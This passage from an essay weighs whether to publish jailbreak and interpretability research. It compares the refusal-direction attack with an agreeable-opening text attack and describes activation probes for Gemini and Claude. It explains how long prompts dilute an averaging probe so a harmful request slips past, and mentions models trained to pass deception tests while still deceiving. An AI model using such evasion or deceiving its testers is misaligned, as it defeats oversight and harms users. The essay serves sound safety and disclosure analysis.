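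These precautions probably do little to stop a capable rival, who can use the published method and an open model to generate new prompts. Withholding the wording of a handwritten jailbreak makes more difference, because the wording is most of what an attacker needs.

*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes an attack that uses a closed model's fine-tuning service. Its authors promised to release their source code but not the exact trigger phrase. They planned to share their findings with OpenAI after publication, whereas software security researchers usually warn the vendor before publishing.

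Researchers who publish black-box jailbreaks can't defend publication by saying that attackers would need the model's weights. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) instead relies on a judgement that defenders will benefit more than attackers, and concedes that adversaries may adapt its general ideas. Whether that judgement is right depends on how quickly companies respond, which the authors don't control.

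### The 2023 debate about interpretability research

A year before the refusal paper, researchers were already arguing about whether to publish interpretability work, but for a different reason. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether understanding neural networks would speed up AI capabilities more than AI safety. One of the two later recalled in a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that a new model design called H3 had helped prompt the discussion. Some safety researchers feared that H3 was a capabilities advance that had come out of interpretability.

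Nearly all the worries in the post are of this kind. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers that drew on Anthropic's interpretability work to improve models, and thought better interpretability would probably lead to more such papers. Their smaller worries include hype and the chance that future AI systems will read about how people test them.

The closest item to an attack in the post is "leaking the alignment test set". If researchers publish their tools for detecting deception, developers may train their own models until they pass, defeating the test, and the models may still deceive in ways the tools don't cover. The post doesn't discuss a rival using interpretability to jailbreak or sabotage someone else's model.

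In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered detection methods such as probing, which trains a small classifier on a model's activations, less risky because these methods rarely lead to better model designs. But SCAV and Subspace Rerouting both use such classifiers to guide jailbreaks, so work that looks harmless by that standard can still help an attacker.

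Other researchers disagreed about secrecy. Nanda, who contributed an opinion to the post, opposed it, arguing that the field needed to grow and that research that is harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. Nate Soares wanted interpretability researchers to share results with each other but not with others. He wrote *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* mainly to keep people aware that openness has a downside.

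Hobbhahn and Chan make two general points that apply just as well to attacks. Nobody can take back a published finding, and a few findings have most of the impact. A run of harmless papers is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Nanda didn't expect the refusal paper to be a big deal.

### Comparing a finding with a jailbreak

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends considering how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers and scales, and whether anyone can patch it. It also distinguishes information that documents a weakness from information that makes exploiting it much easier. For a rival without the target's weights, the main considerations are whether it could do as well without the finding, whether the finding works on systems it can't inspect, and whether it will still work on the next model.

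Each argument for publishing addresses only one concern. Arditi and colleagues argued that attackers could already do as well by fine-tuning. Another argument is that the finding doesn't carry over to closed systems, because attackers can't access their weights. Cakar and colleagues' fourth assumption is about whether the finding lasts.

The table covers all three questions for the refusal direction and for the simple text attack from Mishra and colleagues, which gets a model to start its answer as if it had agreed to help.

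| Question | Refusal direction | Agreeable-opening attack |
|---|---|---|
| Could a rival do as well without it? | Yes on an open model, by fine-tuning. Partly on a closed one, by making many more attempts | Almost certainly, because the trick is easy to rediscover |
| Does it work on systems the rival can't inspect? | The edit doesn't. Text made with it raised success on GPT-4o from 56% to 76% | It needs no internals, but the tests covered only open models, and some services may not let users start the model's answer |
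| Does it outlast the next model? | The edit still worked on a large open model in 2026, after some adaptation. Nobody has published a test of text made with it on the latest closed models | It failed completely on a model with extra safety training, while steering still worked |

The refusal direction is more durable than the text attack, partly because it is a method and the text attack is a single trick. Wordings go out of date quickly, as OpenAI found when it tried old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra. A suffix made with the refusal direction could also stop working, and the attacker would then run the search again on a newer surrogate. But an attacker can also rerun PAIR, which needs only the target's answers. Durability is therefore a reason for caution about publishing any automated attack, whether or not it uses interpretability.

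The clearest difference is in the middle row. A rival can type a jailbreak directly into a closed system, but has to do extra work to turn the refusal direction into text, and the gain from that work is uncertain on current models.

### What defenders gain

Companies have begun to use the same kind of internal signal to protect their own models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that read Gemini's activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

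A probe costs very little to run because the model computes the activations anyway. The simplest kind scores the activation $x_j$ at each token against a learned vector $w$, much as one measures a component along the refusal direction, and averages the scores over $n$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Long prompts can hide a harmful request from this probe. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when the average token score $s$ is above zero, harmless tokens score $-1$, and a prompt contains five harmful tokens that score 5 each. If the prompt has 10 tokens, the average is $(25 - 5)/10 = 2$ and the alarm goes off. If it has 1,000, the average is $(25 - 995)/1000 = -0.97$ and the request gets through. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest score, or the highest average over a short stretch, so that a few harmful tokens stand out.

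They also passed requests to a language model when the probe was unsure. One configuration made fewer errors than sending everything to the language model, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, so the probes are more useful against ordinary misuse than against a determined state.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe was nearly as hard to fool as separate classifier models, and the classifiers' mistakes overlapped less with the probe's than with each other's. Adding a probe to a classifier therefore helps more than adding another classifier of the same kind, because a text that fools the first classifier is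 less likely to fool the probe too.

The need for internal access helps protect the operator's model, but it also prevents some defenders from using steering. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses steering to make reasoning models safer, and notes that this requires at least partial access to internal states, which commercial services may not offer. A company that rents a closed model depends on the provider to add a steering defence like CounterSteer.

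Companies could use this research without publishing it, but they would have less to build on. Kramár and colleagues started from four previously published probe designs. Nanda reports that the refusal paper inspired some research at every leading AI company, and that researchers at Meta worked on defending against its technique.

Outside auditors also depend on these methods. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit and that auditors should have white-box access. For example, Anthropic's steering of Claude 4.5 brought out unsafe behaviour that standard tests had hardly shown. Keeping steering research secret would make such audits harder, and a rival with an open model could still fine-tune away the model's refusals.

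### What governments have said

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, calls for investment in interpretability. In a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), it describes the inner workings of leading AI systems as poorly understood. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* reports that the defence research agency DARPA would lead new research programmes with the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. According to the American Institute of Physics, the plan also makes interpretability a priority for the next national AI research strategy.

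The government's interest is largely military. In its commentary, the Institute for Law & AI welcomes the plan's recognition that interpretability matters for using advanced AI in defence and national security. It expects the plan's three recommended actions on interpretability to make leading AI systems more secure. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) scheduled the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to testify on how to carry out the plan.

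These proposals would expand interpretability research, and none of them limits what researchers may publish about a model's internals. Governments can still keep findings secret without a public rule. A military agency can require the researchers it funds to clear their results before publishing, and an intelligence agency can classify its own work. American agencies would have a reason for secrecy if they found a weakness in DeepSeek's open models that was also present in systems an adversary had built from them.
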